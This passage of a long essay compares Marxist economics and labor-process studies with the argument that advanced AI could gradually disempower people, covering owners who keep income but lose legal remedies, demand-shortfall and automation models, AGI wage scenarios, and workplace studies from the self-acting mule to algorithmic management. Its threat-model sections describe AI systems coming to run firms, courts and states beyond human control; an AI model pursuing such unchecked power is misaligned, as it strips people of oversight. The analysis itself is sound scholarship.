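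*Inhuman Power* is the strongest evidence that class analysis can reach the disempowerment argument's conclusion without drawing on AI safety work. In both accounts, competition drives the process and people in general lose. Dyer-Witheford and his co-authors blame capitalism, which they say has a built-in drive to recruit workers and then replace them with machines. Kulveit and colleagues expect similar pressure on states and culture. On their account, abolishing private property would not be enough, since a communist government competing with other governments could also hand its decisions to AI.

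Trammell and Patel write that a society that wanted only an efficient economy and equal incomes could let the state own all the capital and share out the proceeds. It would not need central planning, because AI entrepreneurs could still compete with one another. But Trammell and Patel prefer to spread capital among many owners because that also spreads power. A Marxist who favored state ownership would have to explain how citizens could control the state once it no longer needed their work.

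### Income without control

An owner might keep an income but lose control of the businesses that pay it, and it is not obvious whether that should count as disempowerment. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, asks what would have to be true for an increase in AI's power to leave people powerless. One way to answer this for owners is to look at people who already receive income from assets they do not manage.

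Hundreds of millions of people have pensions invested in companies whose managers they could not name. Beren notes that even large investors have little control over the managers of companies they own, and mostly use that control to prevent the worst abuses. The heir to a family trust may have a large income but no right to touch the capital. Few people would call a pensioner or an heir disempowered for this reason alone. If limited control were enough to disempower an owner, most shareholders would have lost their power long before AI, and so would Marx's capitalists, who have to follow the market.

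If the payments stop, shareholders can usually sell, vote out the directors or sue, and the heir can take the trustees to court. They seldom use these powers, but managers know they could. An owner whose businesses, bank and courts all ran on AI might receive much more money but have no such remedy. The payments would then depend on what the AI systems happened to do. It makes sense to call that owner disempowered from the moment the remedies stop working, even if the payments continue.

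By this standard, the relative disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe includes two situations. In one, people's share of the economy shrinks but courts still enforce their claims, so they lose influence over what the economy produces but keep control of what they own. In the other, nobody can enforce the claims, and people lose both. Growth figures and dividends might look the same in either case, so the best evidence would come from disputes, such as a court case over whether an AI-run company must pay its shareholders against its managers' wishes, and whether the court could enforce its ruling.

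Some people think that sharing control would be acceptable. *The Moral Argument for Giving AIs Autonomy* uses the comparison with the aristocracy to describe how people and AI systems could share power peacefully. Beren says that a modestly rich person today probably lives better than a powerful lord did several centuries ago. Beren's comparison leaves out the lord's tenants, whose descendants became better off partly because factories needed workers.

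Class differences among people would remain if AI made the decisions but AI-run companies still paid their shareholders. Someone with a million shares would live very differently from someone with none, and Marxist writers could describe that difference in familiar terms. They would have more trouble explaining who was in charge, because even the large shareholder would not be making the decisions.

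## Economic models of production without wage earners

Shareholders can collect dividends only if companies make profits, and companies make profits by selling things, mostly to people who live on wages. If machines did nearly all the work, few people would have wages to spend. Marxists debated this problem in the early twentieth century, and some thought a shortage of buyers would bring capitalism down. The AI disempowerment argument holds only if they were wrong. If companies can't profit without wage earners as customers, people keep some influence over the economy even after employers stop needing their work.

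### Luxemburg, Tugan-Baranovsky and Kalecki

Rosa Luxemburg, a Polish-born revolutionary and economist, made the realization problem the center of her book *The Accumulation of Capital* (1913). A mill owner's surplus value at first consists of cloth, which the owner has to sell for money. The workers can't buy all of it, because their wages are lower than the value they added. Owners buy some goods for themselves, but they also want to save part of their profit to expand, and Luxemburg asked who buys the goods that correspond to that part. If owners buy machines from one another, the machines will produce even more goods the next year, which will also need buyers. She concluded that capitalism depends on customers outside it, such as peasants and people in the colonies, and would run into trouble once it had absorbed them all.

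Mikhail Tugan-Baranovsky, an economist from the Russian Empire, had already denied that there was a problem. He thought machine makers could sell to other machine makers indefinitely, as long as industries grew in the right proportions. In 1905 he imagined the extreme case, in which machines had replaced every worker except one. That worker would run all the machinery, producing new machines and whatever the capitalists wanted to consume, and capital would keep growing. His economy resembles the production web, except that it still has human owners. Luxemburg thought that producing more and more machines for their own sake was absurd from a capitalist's point of view, but even if she was right, that would not make it impossible.

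In the 1930s the Polish economist Michał Kalecki worked out what the answer depends on. In his simplest case there is no government or foreign trade, and workers spend everything they earn. National income consists of wages and profits, and it must equal total spending:

wages + profits = workers' consumption + capitalists' consumption + investment

Workers' consumption equals their wages, so the two cancel out:

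profits = capitalists' consumption + investment

Suppose wages are 60 and profits are 40, and owners spend 15 on themselves and 25 on new buildings and machines. Firms then automate, and wages fall to 20. If owners still spend 40, profits stay at 40 and national income falls from 100 to 60, because firms lose as much in sales as they save in wages. To keep national income at 100, owners would have to double their spending to 80, whether on data centers or yachts, and their profits would also rise to 80.

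In 1967 Kalecki argued that Tugan-Baranovsky and Luxemburg were each half right. Tugan-Baranovsky saw that owners' spending could replace workers' spending, but he had no reason to think it would, since each owner invests separately and only when the prospects look good. Luxemburg recognized that there might be too few buyers but was wrong to think that the additional ones had to come from outside capitalism.

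### The Citrini scenario

The dispute reached Wall Street in February 2026, when the investment research firm Citrini Research published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, an essay written as a report from June 2028. In the story, US unemployment has reached 10.2% and the S&P 500 share index has fallen 38% from its peak. Companies lay off office workers and spend part of the savings on AI, which improves and allows more layoffs. The laid-off workers spend less, so other companies lose sales and cut jobs to protect their profits. A product manager who earned $180,000 a year ends up making $45,000 as an Uber driver, and thousands of people like her push down drivers' pay. The essay calls the result "Ghost GDP", meaning output that appears in the national statistics but does not circulate among consumers. Citrini presents the story as a scenario, not a prediction.

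One of Citrini's examples is a company that used to spend $100 million a year on staff and $5 million on AI, and now spends $70 million on staff and $20 million on AI. Its workers have lost $30 million a year, half of which goes to AI suppliers and half to the company's owners. By Kalecki's reasoning, total spending falls only if the suppliers and owners spend less of that $30 million than the workers would have. In Citrini's scenario, AI suppliers spend heavily on data centers throughout the crisis, which would replace at least some of the lost demand.

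Frank Flight made a similar point in a reply for the trading firm Citadel Securities (2026). If measured output rises, then consumption, investment, government spending or net exports must have risen too. Owners spend a smaller share of their income than workers do, but they still spend. Flight argues that a lasting collapse in demand would require AI to replace nearly all labor while governments did nothing and investment opportunities disappeared. He also expects the cost of computing to limit automation, because if every company tried to replace its staff at once, that cost would rise until people were cheaper for some tasks.

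Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, is too generous in treating this reply as a refutation. The identity between spending and output rules out "Ghost GDP" in the literal sense of output that nobody pays for, but it also holds in a depression, and falling demand could still leave factories idle and keep output from rising. Flight's other evidence, such as an 11% rise in job postings for software engineers over the previous year, described the labor market of early 2026 and is weak evidence about 2028. The limit on computing power is real, but each new data center raises it.

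The Kent Clark Center's *A New Kind of AI Worry* reports that 61% of a panel of finance economists, weighted by confidence, were uncertain whether an AI productivity boom would substantially lower the share prices of companies with many office workers. About 10% thought it would. One economist, Anil Kashyap, objected that large organizations could not change as quickly as Citrini assumes. The panel was judging share prices, not whether consumers would run out of money.

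Flight accepts that labor's share of income could collapse if AI could replace nearly everyone cheaply, but he argues that total demand would hold up because owners, companies and governments would do the spending. This argument is more reassuring for investors than for workers. The AI safety writers describe much the same economy and consider it a disaster.

### The layoff trap

In Citrini's story, each company acts sensibly, but together they ruin one another. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) explains why companies might not stop even if they see this coming.

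The model describes one industry with *N* identical firms. Replacing a worker with AI saves a firm *s*, which is the wage *w* minus the cost of the AI, *c*. Firms automate the easiest jobs first, so installing AI in the next job costs *k*α, where α is the share of jobs the firm has already automated. Laid-off workers recover a fraction η of their old wage from new jobs or benefits, and workers spend a fraction λ of their income on the industry's products. Each automated job therefore reduces the industry's sales by *ℓ* = λ(1 − η)*w*.

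All the firms share this loss equally, so the firm that automates the job bears only *ℓ*/*N* of it. It keeps automating until the next job would bring no further gain:

*s* − *ℓ*/*N* − *k*α = 0, which gives α = (*s* − *ℓ*/*N*)/*k*

If the firms decided together, they would count the whole loss:

*s* − *ℓ* − *k*α = 0, which gives α = (*s* − *ℓ*)/*k*

Now let the wage be 1, the AI cost 0.30 and *k* equal 1. Laid-off workers recover 30% of their wages, and workers spend half of their income on the industry's products. Each automated job saves the firm 0.70. It also reduces workers' income by 0.70, so the industry loses 0.5 × 0.70 = 0.35 in sales. The table shows the results for firms with 100 jobs each, compared with no automation. Workers' income includes what laid-off workers recover.

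| Number of firms | Jobs automated | Change in each firm's profit | Workers' income per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 35% | +6.1 | 75.5 |
| Two | 52.5% | +4.6 | 63.3 |
| Very many | 70% | 0 | 51 |

A single firm bears the whole loss of sales, so it stops automating at 35%, which is also the best rate for a group of firms acting together. When there are very many firms, each ignores its tiny share of the loss and automates 70%. Per job, the savings minus the lost sales come to 0.35 × 0.70 = 0.245, and installation costs come to 0.70²/2, which is also 0.245. The firms therefore replace most of their workers and earn exactly what they earned before. Firms that foresee this result still automate 70%, because that is the best choice for each of them whatever the others do.

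This result depends on the strong assumption, in the basic model, that owners spend nothing on the industry's products. When income moves from wages to profits, the industry loses the workers' spending and gains none from owners. The money firms pay for AI and its installation also leaves the industry. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that a model of one industry understates the danger, since layoffs in one industry reduce sales in others. But such a model also leaves out what owners and AI suppliers buy elsewhere, so it could just as easily overstate the danger.

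They relax the assumption in an extension where owners spend part of their profits on the industry's products. If owners spend half, two firms automate about 47% of jobs instead of 52.5%. With very many firms, the rate remains 70% because each firm still bears almost none of the loss it causes. The owners also have no extra profit to spend at that point. In a version without installation costs, automation stops reducing total sales once owners spend at least *ℓ*/*s* (half in this example) of their profits in the industry.

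Firms in the model always sell everything they make, so there is no realization problem in Luxemburg's sense. When buyers have less money, prices and profits fall, and anyone who still has an income gets cheaper goods.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas propose a tax on each automated job equal to the loss it imposes on other firms, *ℓ*(1 − 1/*N*). With very many firms in the example, the tax is 0.35 and cuts automation from 70% to 35%. The revenue could pay for retraining, and the tax could shrink as more laid-off workers found good jobs. A tax on profits would not work, because it takes the same fraction of profit whatever the firm does, so the most profitable choice stays the same. A universal basic income would raise every firm's sales but would give no firm a reason to automate less. Unions could narrow the gap by winning severance pay, which laid-off workers would spend, but most of the lost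 sales fall on firms the union doesn't bargain with.

A government that cared only about profits would still want this tax, since owners as a group gain from it. Marx similarly thought that laws limiting the working day protected mill owners' supply of labor, though competition kept individual owners from shortening hours on their own. In the layoff trap, owners need people as customers, but it takes a state to make them act accordingly.

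### A trap with a way out

*The Reverse Big Push* (Banerjee and Wang, 2026) starts from the same loss of customers but reaches a more hopeful conclusion. It considers a region's service firms, such as law offices and design studios, that all already use AI. Each firm can keep its full team alongside the AI or let the AI replace part of the team. A full team provides a better service, so the firm keeps more of each dollar of sales after paying for AI. But the firm must pay the team even when business is slow.

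In a simple version of the model, a firm with a full team pays 100 in wages and keeps 60 cents of each dollar of sales after AI fees. An automated firm pays 50 in wages and keeps 40 cents. Clients elsewhere spend 210 per firm, and local workers spend half their wages on local services. Sales per firm are therefore 260 if every firm keeps its team and 235 if every firm automates. One firm's choice hardly affects the market. If the other firms keep their teams, it earns a profit of 56 by keeping its own and 54 by automating. If the others automate, it earns 41 by keeping its team and 44 by automating.

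| | Other firms keep their teams | Other firms automate |
|---|---|---|
| This firm keeps its team | 56 | 41 |
| This firm automates | 54 | 44 |

If the other firms keep their teams, this firm will too, because its payoff is 56 if it keeps its team and 54 if it automates. If the others automate, it will also automate, because its payoff is then 44 rather than 41. Either outcome can last, but every firm is better off when they all keep their teams. Which outcome the region ends up in may depend on expectations, because firms that expect the market to shrink will automate, which makes it shrink.

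Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model requires a tax for as long as layoffs reduce workers' spending, because automating is always profitable. Banerjee and Wang's model requires only a temporary payment from automated firms to firms with full teams, because once every firm has rebuilt its team, keeping it is the profitable choice. The models also differ on the effect of ownership. Spending by owners reduces excess automation in the first model, but in the second, local ownership can make the bad outcome possible under a wider range of conditions, because AI fees leave the region no matter who owns the firms.

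AI fees don't leave the world economy, so this last result applies more to a town than to capitalism. The remedy also depends on people making the service better. If an automated firm in the example could keep 60 cents of each dollar too, it would earn 106 while the others kept their teams, and no temporary payment would make teams profitable again. Banerjee and Wang find that AI that works better unsupervised pushes firms in this direction. Their remedy suits an economy in which people still add something that AI cannot, and AI safety writers expect that condition to disappear.

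### Whether machines create value

In both of these models, owners can profit from machine production if somebody buys the output. Marx's theory of value leads to a problem that extra spending by buyers could not fix. Marx defined the rate of profit as surplus value divided by the owner's total spending on equipment, materials and wages. In his theory, only living workers create surplus value, so the rate tends to fall as owners spend more on machinery and less on workers. He accepted that cheaper machines or more intense work could delay the fall.

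Song (2026), in *AGI and the Limits of Value Production*, applies this to AGI. An economy has *L* jobs at wage *w*, and AI has replaced a share α of them at a cost of *m* each. Workers create *e* of surplus value for every unit of wages, and existing equipment is worth *c₀*. The rate of profit is then

*ew*(1 − α)*L* / (*c₀* + *m*α*L* + *w*(1 − α)*L*)

Song's starting values are 100 jobs, a wage of 1, surplus value of 1.2 per unit of wages, and equipment worth 40. Without AI, the rate of profit is 120/140, or 86%. If AI replaces half of the workers at a cost of 0.5 each, the rate is 60/115, or 52%. If it replaces 90% of them, the rate is 12/95, or 13%, and if it replaces all of them, the rate is zero. In Song's own simulation, the rate first rises to 92%, because the amount of work grows while AI is still too expensive to use much. The rate is below 5% when AI has replaced 99% of workers,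 even though AI costs almost nothing by then.

When an owner in this economy replaces a worker, the owner saves 1 in wages, but the economy loses 2.2 in new value. In Song's model, firms adopt AI when it becomes cheaper than the wage, but the model leaves out the competition that would lead them to hurt themselves as a group. Marx's shirtmaker example explains that competition, since each shirtmaker has to copy its competitor's machine and none keeps the extra profit. The firms in the layoff trap also forfeit a gain by automating, but they lose customers, whereas Marx's owners lose the source of their profit.

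The formula gives zero at full replacement because Song assumes that AI creates no new value. Song doesn't defend this premise, and most economists reject it. If 100 robots build 110 new robots in a year, wear out in the process and need no human help, their owner ends the year with ten more robots, a return of 10%, although nobody has worked. The Russian economist Vladimir Dmitriev described an economy of this kind in 1898 to show that profit does not require living labor. A related objection is that a horse also produces more than it costs to feed, so the theory needs a reason to count the worker's surplus and not the horse's.

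In 1961 the Japanese economist Nobuo Okishio raised a more technical objection. Capitalists adopt a new method only if it lowers their costs at current prices. Okishio proved that if real wages stay the same, such methods cannot lower the general rate of profit once prices have adjusted. Some Marxists reply that real wages do rise, or that Okishio's proof does not adequately account for long-lived machinery and prices that change during production. These replies may show that the rate of profit can fall in some circumstances, but they do not show that it must fall to zero when production no longer employs workers.

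A Marxist can answer the robot and horse examples by saying that value is a relation between people who exchange the products of their labor. An economy without workers would therefore have no value, however many robots it had. This answer is consistent, but it makes the theory much less useful for making predictions about power. Milanovic notes that Marx's capitalists stop investing when profit disappears. But the owner of 110 robots has a good reason to keep investing, and can use them to build a palace or an army whether or not anything in that economy has value in Marx's sense.

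### Wages when machines can do everything

Economists who model AGI mostly don't address who would buy the output. Their growth models assume, as Tugan-Baranovsky did, that people invest whatever they do not consume. Economists therefore can't use these models to test whether demand would collapse, but they can use them to work out what would happen to wages if it didn't.

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024), wages depend on a race between automation and the building of new machines. Suppose each product takes an hour of work, and the economy has 100 hours of human work and 300 hours of machine work available. With no automation, people make 100 products and can earn one product per hour. When machines can do half of the work on each product, people have time to do the other half for 200 products, and there is machine time to spare. Human work is scarce, so the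 wage can rise to two products per hour. When machines can do four fifths of the work, people have time to do the remaining fifth for 500 products, but people and machines together have only enough hours to make 400. Some people must now do work that machines can also do, so the wage falls to what machine time earns, one product per hour.

With 600 hours of machine time, people would still have been scarce, and the wage could have reached five products per hour. More machines can therefore protect wages as long as some work needs people, but once machines can do everything, adding more can't make people scarce again.

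*Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (Korinek, 2024) summarizes four scenarios, including the wage collapse that Kulveit and colleagues reproduce and the recovery that Drago and Laine mention. In the main version of the collapse, AI can do everything within 20 years. In a faster version, wages start to collapse in the third year. If there are always harder tasks that AI cannot yet do, wages can keep rising.

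Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, is less pessimistic about pay but more pessimistic about how much human work will matter to the economy. He distinguishes bottleneck work, which the economy needs to keep growing, from supplementary work, which it does not. As computing power expands, AI takes over all bottleneck work and may leave some supplementary work to people. Wages settle at the value of the computing power needed to do the same work. Some workers' pay would fall along the way, but pay in general need not keep falling. Labor's share of income still approaches zero, because computing power grows without limit and the number of people does not. For example, if total wages stay at 60 while national income grows from 100 to 6,000, labor's share falls from 60% to 1%.

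Fortune (2026) quotes Restrepo's suggestion that much of today's work "may never be automated", because computing power would have more important uses. Most people could then still have jobs, but growth would continue even if they all went on strike. In Marx's account, workers had power because owners lost money when work stopped. These workers would have very little of that power, so even full employment would not rule out disempowerment.

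### How far a shortage of buyers would protect people

A shortage of buyers could make the transition painful. If wages fell within a few years and owners and governments were slow to spend more, the economy could fall into a deep slump, as Kalecki's equation shows. A slump might also slow AI down by making investors cautious. But companies with falling sales have a reason to cut costs, and Citrini describes firms that automate more when business is bad, as do Banerjee and Wang.

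The protection weakens as the technology improves. If the firms in the layoff trap could agree on how many workers to keep, they would keep 65%, mainly because AI is hard to install in the remaining jobs. If installation costs fell from *k* = 1 to *k* = 0.35, the best joint rate, (*s* − *ℓ*)/*k*, would rise from 35% to 100%. Each firm's profit would rise by 17.5 per 100 jobs, even though workers' income would have fallen to 30% of its old level. The trap would be gone, and owners would have no common interest in keeping anyone employed.

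Governments could prevent a slump and keep people fed by giving them money to spend, but people would be customers only for as long as the government chose to pay them. Owners and states could also spend the money themselves on data centers, weapons or anything else that machines can build. The models do not require investors to lose interest in an economy with so few consumers, though Luxemburg may have been right that they eventually would. A state that wanted a larger army than its rival would not need consumers to justify building one.

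Missing demand is therefore mainly a transitional problem and a poor safeguard against disempowerment. It could still matter politically, because a slump that began while most people had jobs and votes would hurt owners as well as workers, and both groups might then support the same restrictions on automation. Owners would have less reason to support them once they could prosper without wage earners as workers or customers.

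## Workplace studies of machinery, skill and control

Most of labor-process theory consists of studies of real workplaces that test whether machinery weakens workers in the way Marx described. The researchers often found that employers did not get the results they had hoped for. In most economic models, by contrast, a firm that replaces a worker gets the saving it expected.

### Braverman on skill

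Harry Braverman worked as a coppersmith and in the steel industry before he wrote *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974). The book draws on his own experience, management manuals and occupational statistics, rather than a study of one workplace, to argue that managers had separated the planning of work from doing it. His main example was Frederick Taylor, the American engineer behind "scientific management", who timed each movement in a job and then dictated how to do it. On Braverman's account, managers following Taylor collect what workers know, keep the planning to themselves and use their monopoly over this knowledge to control every step of the work.

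Braverman called the result deskilling, and he took the economic reason for it from Charles Babbage, the nineteenth-century designer of calculating machines. Suppose a job takes ten hours. Two of them need a craftsman who earns $30 an hour, and anyone could do the other eight for $10 an hour. A craftsman who does the whole job costs $300, while splitting it costs $60 plus $80, or $140. The employer also needs the craftsman for only two hours instead of ten. Monthly Review's *Braverman, Monopoly Capital, and AI* quotes Taylor's admission that his system would reach its full potential only when "men of smaller caliber and attainments" ran almost all the machines.

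Braverman deliberately left out how workers saw their jobs and fought back, and critics complained that this made workers look passive. The evidence on skill is also mixed. MacKenzie's *Marx and the Machine* (1984) sums up a decade of research by calling deskilling only "a tendency". Employers want profit, and they try to eliminate skilled work only where it gets in the way of profit. Machinery also creates skilled jobs, such as computer programming, which was a good example when MacKenzie used it in 1984 but is a weaker one now that AI writes so much code.

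Adler (1990), in *Marx, Machines, and Skill*, doubts that Marx expected skill to decline in the long run. Marx wrote that industries which keep changing their methods need workers who can do varied work, and he saw technical schools as an early response to this need. Adler suggests that Marx saw deskilling as a local, short-term effect within a long-term rise in skill, though he offers this only as a plausible reading. If he is right, Marx's theory implies that workers become more capable of organizing as machinery develops, which makes it less like the AI disempowerment argument.

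### Consent and control

Michael Burawoy, a British sociologist, spent ten months in 1974 and 1975 as a machine operator in a Chicago engine plant. By chance, another sociologist, Donald Roy, had worked in the same plant thirty years earlier. In *Manufacturing Consent* (1979), Burawoy asked why his fellow workers worked as hard as they did. He attributed their effort to a game they called "making out". Operators earned a bonus for beating the quota on each job, and they took pride in beating it, competed with each other and cut corners. They also kept their output below a certain level so that managers would not raise the quota. The game made a dull shift pass faster, and the company got its output with little pressure from managers.

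Burawoy studied one unionized plant in a large corporation, and many workplaces rely on fear instead. But his operators had something to bargain with, because the company needed their effort and could not simply order them to give it. *Industry and Labour* (1977), by the economist Andrew Friedman, makes a related distinction between "direct control", which treats workers like machines, and "responsible autonomy", which tries to win their loyalty by giving them some freedom.

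Richard Edwards, an American economist, used the histories of large US companies to classify methods of control in *Contested Terrain* (1979). He argued that any system of control has to direct work, evaluate it and discipline workers. In small firms a boss does all this in person, which Edwards called simple control. Technical control builds direction into the machinery, as when an assembly line sets the pace. Bureaucratic control relies on written rules, job grades and promotion, so that a worker obeys company policy more than any particular supervisor. Edwards presented these roughly as historical stages, but they often exist side by side, as they may in a modern warehouse with a conveyor belt, a points system for lateness and a bullying manager.

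### Two ways to automate a lathe

David Noble, a historian of technology, asked in *Forces of Production* (1984) why American industry automated machine tools as it did. Machine tools cut metal into parts, and after the Second World War engineers had two ways to automate them. With record-playback, a skilled machinist made the first part by hand while the machine recorded the movements, then the machine repeated them. With numerical control, a programmer in an office worked out the movements from a drawing and put them on tape. Industry adopted numerical control, and Noble used archives and interviews to argue that managers preferred it because it took control of the pace of production away from machinists. MacKenzie quotes one of Noble's engineers, who had worked on both systems, as saying that numerical control put control "firmly in the hands of management".

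Noble's evidence of motive is good, but it does not isolate that motive from others. The US Air Force paid for much of the early work on numerical control and wanted aircraft parts with complicated curves, which a machinist would have struggled to make by hand even once. The managers' hopes were also only partly met, because metal bends and tools wear. As one machinist put it, "Drills run. End mills walk. Machines creep." Companies still needed experienced people beside the "automatic" machines to prevent scrap and expensive crashes.

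An older case from Chicago shows an employer putting control ahead of cost. In the 1880s Cyrus McCormick II brought molding machines into his farm-machinery plant to break the iron molders' union. According to the account MacKenzie repeats, unskilled workers on the new machines made worse castings at a higher cost. McCormick abandoned the machines after three years, by which time the union was gone.

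### The self-acting mule

The spinning mule is a better test of Marx's account, because Ure made a definite prediction about it and Marx relied on him. A mule stretched and twisted hundreds of cotton threads at once on a carriage that rolled out, then rolled back to wind them up. Spinners guided early mules by hand. *The Creation of a Gendered Division of Labor in Mule Spinning* explains that the larger hand mules required strength, so men had taken over the job before it moved into factories. In 1825 the engineer Richard Roberts patented a self-acting mule after mill owners facing a strike asked him for one.

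Ure wrote in *The Philosophy of Manufactures* (1835) that the new machine would "discharge the greater part of the men spinners" and leave the work to adolescents and children. One mill owner near Stockport expected to save £50 a week by dismissing nearly 40 men. Ure also thought that the more skilled a workman was, the more "self-willed and intractable" he became.

In Lancashire, the center of the British industry, adult male spinners kept their jobs as "minders" of the self-acting mules. They built a strong union, won standard wage lists and kept a fair amount of control over their conditions. The economic historian William Lazonick showed this in research from 1979 onward, and MacKenzie concludes from it that Ure was good evidence of what employers hoped for but not of what happened.

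Lazonick's main explanation is that employers found the minders useful as supervisors. Threads still broke, and assistants called piecers had to lean over the moving carriage and join them. The mill paid the minder by output, and he paid his piecers a fixed wage. Suppose a minder receives 60 shillings a week for the output of a pair of mules, pays 25 to two piecers and keeps 35. If output rises by 10%, he receives 66 shillings and keeps 41, a raise of 17%. This arrangement gave the minder a strong reason to keep the piecers working hard, so the employer needed fewer overseers.

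This arrangement even affected which machines employers chose. Slightly more automatic mules were available, but on those an inattentive operator could leave tangles hidden inside the finished yarn. On the less automatic mules, inattention broke several hundred threads at once, and the minder immediately lost earnings. MacKenzie notes that this made the less automatic mule a rational choice.

The union and its wage lists also protected the minders. Employers who pay by the piece usually cut the rate when output rises, and workers then slow down. In Lancashire, however, both sides kept to the agreed lists, which gave spinners a share of the gains from better machines. *When Piece Rates Work* attributes this partly to community standards and partly to the employers' own interest in limiting competition. Employers still found ways to get more work out of the spinners. In 1889 the union reported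 that most disputes were no longer about old machinery but about "bad work", which usually meant cheap cotton that kept breaking.

The historian Mary Freifeld gave a different explanation in 1986. She argued that the self-acting mule was less automatic than its name suggested and that minders still needed skill to adjust it. If so, employers kept the men partly because they were hard to replace. The two explanations are compatible, but Lazonick attributed much of the minders' power to their authority over other workers.

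Wage figures in *Production Relations, Labor Productivity, and Choice of Technique* (Lazonick 1981) imply that a minder in Oldham in the 1890s earned about twice as much an hour as his senior piecer. Some piecers joined employers in a failed attempt to break up the minder-piecer system. British typesetters protected themselves in a similar way to the minders. Their London union welcomed the Linotype because it did not depend on "boy or girl labour", and campaigned to keep women out of the trade.

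The minders' success had limits. Mill owners in New England brought in ring spinning and talked about it as a way to curb the minders of self-acting mules, whom they found troublesome. Other textile workers had no niche like the minders'. Schneider's *Stranded spinsters* describes how factories had already destroyed the livelihood of hand spinners, nearly all of them women and children. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024) report that handloom weavers' real wages more than halved between 1806 and 1820. The minders survived automation because the self-acting mule still needed a crew. If it had mended its own threads, it would have needed no piecers, and no minder to supervise them.

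### Software that supervises

Employers now use software for much of what minders and foremen used to do, a practice researchers call algorithmic management. In *Algorithms at Work* (2020), a review of the research, Katherine Kellogg, Melissa Valentine and Angèle Christin describe this practice using Edwards's three functions. Software directs workers by limiting or recommending what they do next, evaluates them by recording and rating them, and disciplines them through rewards and replacement.

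Amazon's warehouses are the best-known example. In a 2018 letter about a Baltimore warehouse, an Amazon lawyer wrote that the company's system "automatically generates any warnings or terminations" over productivity, without input from supervisors. The Verge published the letter in 2019 and reported that the warehouse had dismissed about 300 people for low productivity in roughly a year. Amazon said that managers could override the system. The warehouse still needed people to pick and pack. Deranty and Corbin (2022) note in *Artificial Intelligence and work* that such jobs are often done alongside automated systems because people are better or cheaper than machines.

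Delivery companies use similar methods on workers who don't share a workplace. Kathleen Griesbach and colleagues interviewed 55 couriers and surveyed 955 for *Algorithmic Control in Platform Food Delivery Work* (2019). They found that the apps let couriers choose when to work but closely controlled what they did on the job, most strictly at the grocery service Instacart. Lindsey Cameron spent seven years studying ride-hailing and drove for a company herself. In *The Making of the "Good Bad" Job* (2024), she found that the small choices the app constantly gave drivers, such as whether to take the next ride, kept them engaged much as "making out" had engaged Burawoy's machinists.

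Mikamoto (2026), in *Real Subsumption and AI*, argues that AI takes over the role of Braverman's managers, who had to extract knowledge from workers who might resist. AI collects that knowledge as data while people work, so in her view capital no longer needs managers as go-betweens. Her examples come from Japanese manufacturing. Nichirei Foods, the country's largest frozen-food company, uses a Hitachi system to assign workers to production lines, a job that experienced planners used to do. The brewer Kirin built a planning system from the know-how of its brewers, who can take ten years or more to train.

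These cases support part of Mikamoto's argument. Kirin's system takes over planning, and planners and brewers could lose their scarcity value. But Kirin got the knowledge by interviewing skilled workers at each factory, so the workers had to cooperate. In both companies, managers use the system to make plans without the experts, which gives the managers more control. Mikamoto relies on a company press release and news reports from 2017 to 2020, and she did not observe either workplace. She accepts that a new kind of management may emerge to make workers follow the AI.

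In an OECD survey of more than 6,000 firms, published in 2025, managers at about 90% of the American firms reported using at least one tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers. The figure was 79% in four European countries and 40% in Japan. The survey counted simple tracking tools as well as AI, so it gives little indication of how many supervisors have lost their jobs.

Cheaper supervision weakens workers even where it replaces none of them, which is an updated form of Marx's argument. If software can monitor workers for almost nothing, employers have less reason to use promotions or secure jobs to win the consent that Wright described.

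### Generative AI in offices, software and television

*Generative AI at Work* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, tracks more than 5,000 customer-support agents at a software company as an AI assistant that suggested replies spread among them. Agents with the assistant resolved about 15% more problems an hour. New and less skilled agents gained most, while the best gained little. Customers also asked for a manager less often.

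The assistant was trained on the conversations of successful agents and passed their methods on to everyone else. This resembles Taylor's method, except that his left ordinary workers knowing less. Agents who had used the assistant still did better when it was down, which suggests that they had learned from it. But the best agents lost some job security, because an employer that can bring a beginner close to their level in a few months can replace them more cheaply, even if they are as good as ever.

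Studies of software work suggest that AI can help developers finish more work but learn less. In three company experiments with nearly 5,000 developers, Kevin Cui and colleagues found that an AI coding assistant raised completed tasks by about 26%, with larger gains for junior staff. For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 mostly junior engineers to use an unfamiliar programming library, half of them with AI. The AI group scored 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for the others. People who asked the AI to explain things did better than those who let it write the code. The experiment was short and small, but it suggests how a firm could end up with too few people able to check its AI's output.

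AI may also separate planning from doing in a new way. Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues surveyed 319 office workers for *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025). Many said they spent less effort producing work and more checking and combining the AI's output. People who trusted the AI more reported thinking less critically about that output. Braverman's workers carried out other people's plans. The surveyed workers have a job similar to that of the watchman in Marx's notebooks, because they oversee a machine that does much of the work and some of the planning.

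Creative workers can lose control of their work without any AI. *Introduction* (Anderson, Ling and Brophy, 2026) describes a study of British factual television by Anna Zoellner and Angus Dixon. Producers who once shaped a program from idea to final cut now handle separate stages, in what some of them call a "sausage factory". Once managers have divided a job into stages, it is easier to automate one stage at a time.

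### Strikes over AI and automation

The 2023 Hollywood writers' strike lasted 148 days and produced some of the first contract terms on generative AI. The new contract barred studios from treating AI output as a writer's work or using it to reduce a writer's credit and pay. Studios had to tell writers when material given to them came from AI, and could not require them to use AI. The contract also set minimum numbers of writers for most television shows, which limited the replacement of writers more directly than the AI clauses did. It left open whether studios could train AI on old scripts.

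The actors, who struck for 118 days that year, won terms that mostly required studios to pay for replacing them. A studio needed an actor's consent to make a digital replica, and if the replica did work the actor would otherwise have done in that production, the studio had to pay for the days it saved. This removed most of the saving on the actor's wages. But for a synthetic performer who resembled nobody in particular, the studio only had to notify the union and bargain over payment. Video game performers won similar consent rules in 2025 after a strike of almost a year, along with the right to suspend consent for new material from their replicas during a strike, so that an employer could not use a performer's own voice to break it.

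Dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts secured a firmer limit on automation. About 45,000 of them shut ports from Maine to Texas for three days in October 2024 and won raises of around 62% over six years. Their contract, ratified in February 2025 and in force until 2030, keeps a ban on fully automated equipment and lets ports add semi-automated cranes only if they also add union jobs. West Coast dockworkers, whose union was also strong, made the opposite bargain in 1960, accepting new machinery in return for a fund that paid for early retirement and guaranteed wages.

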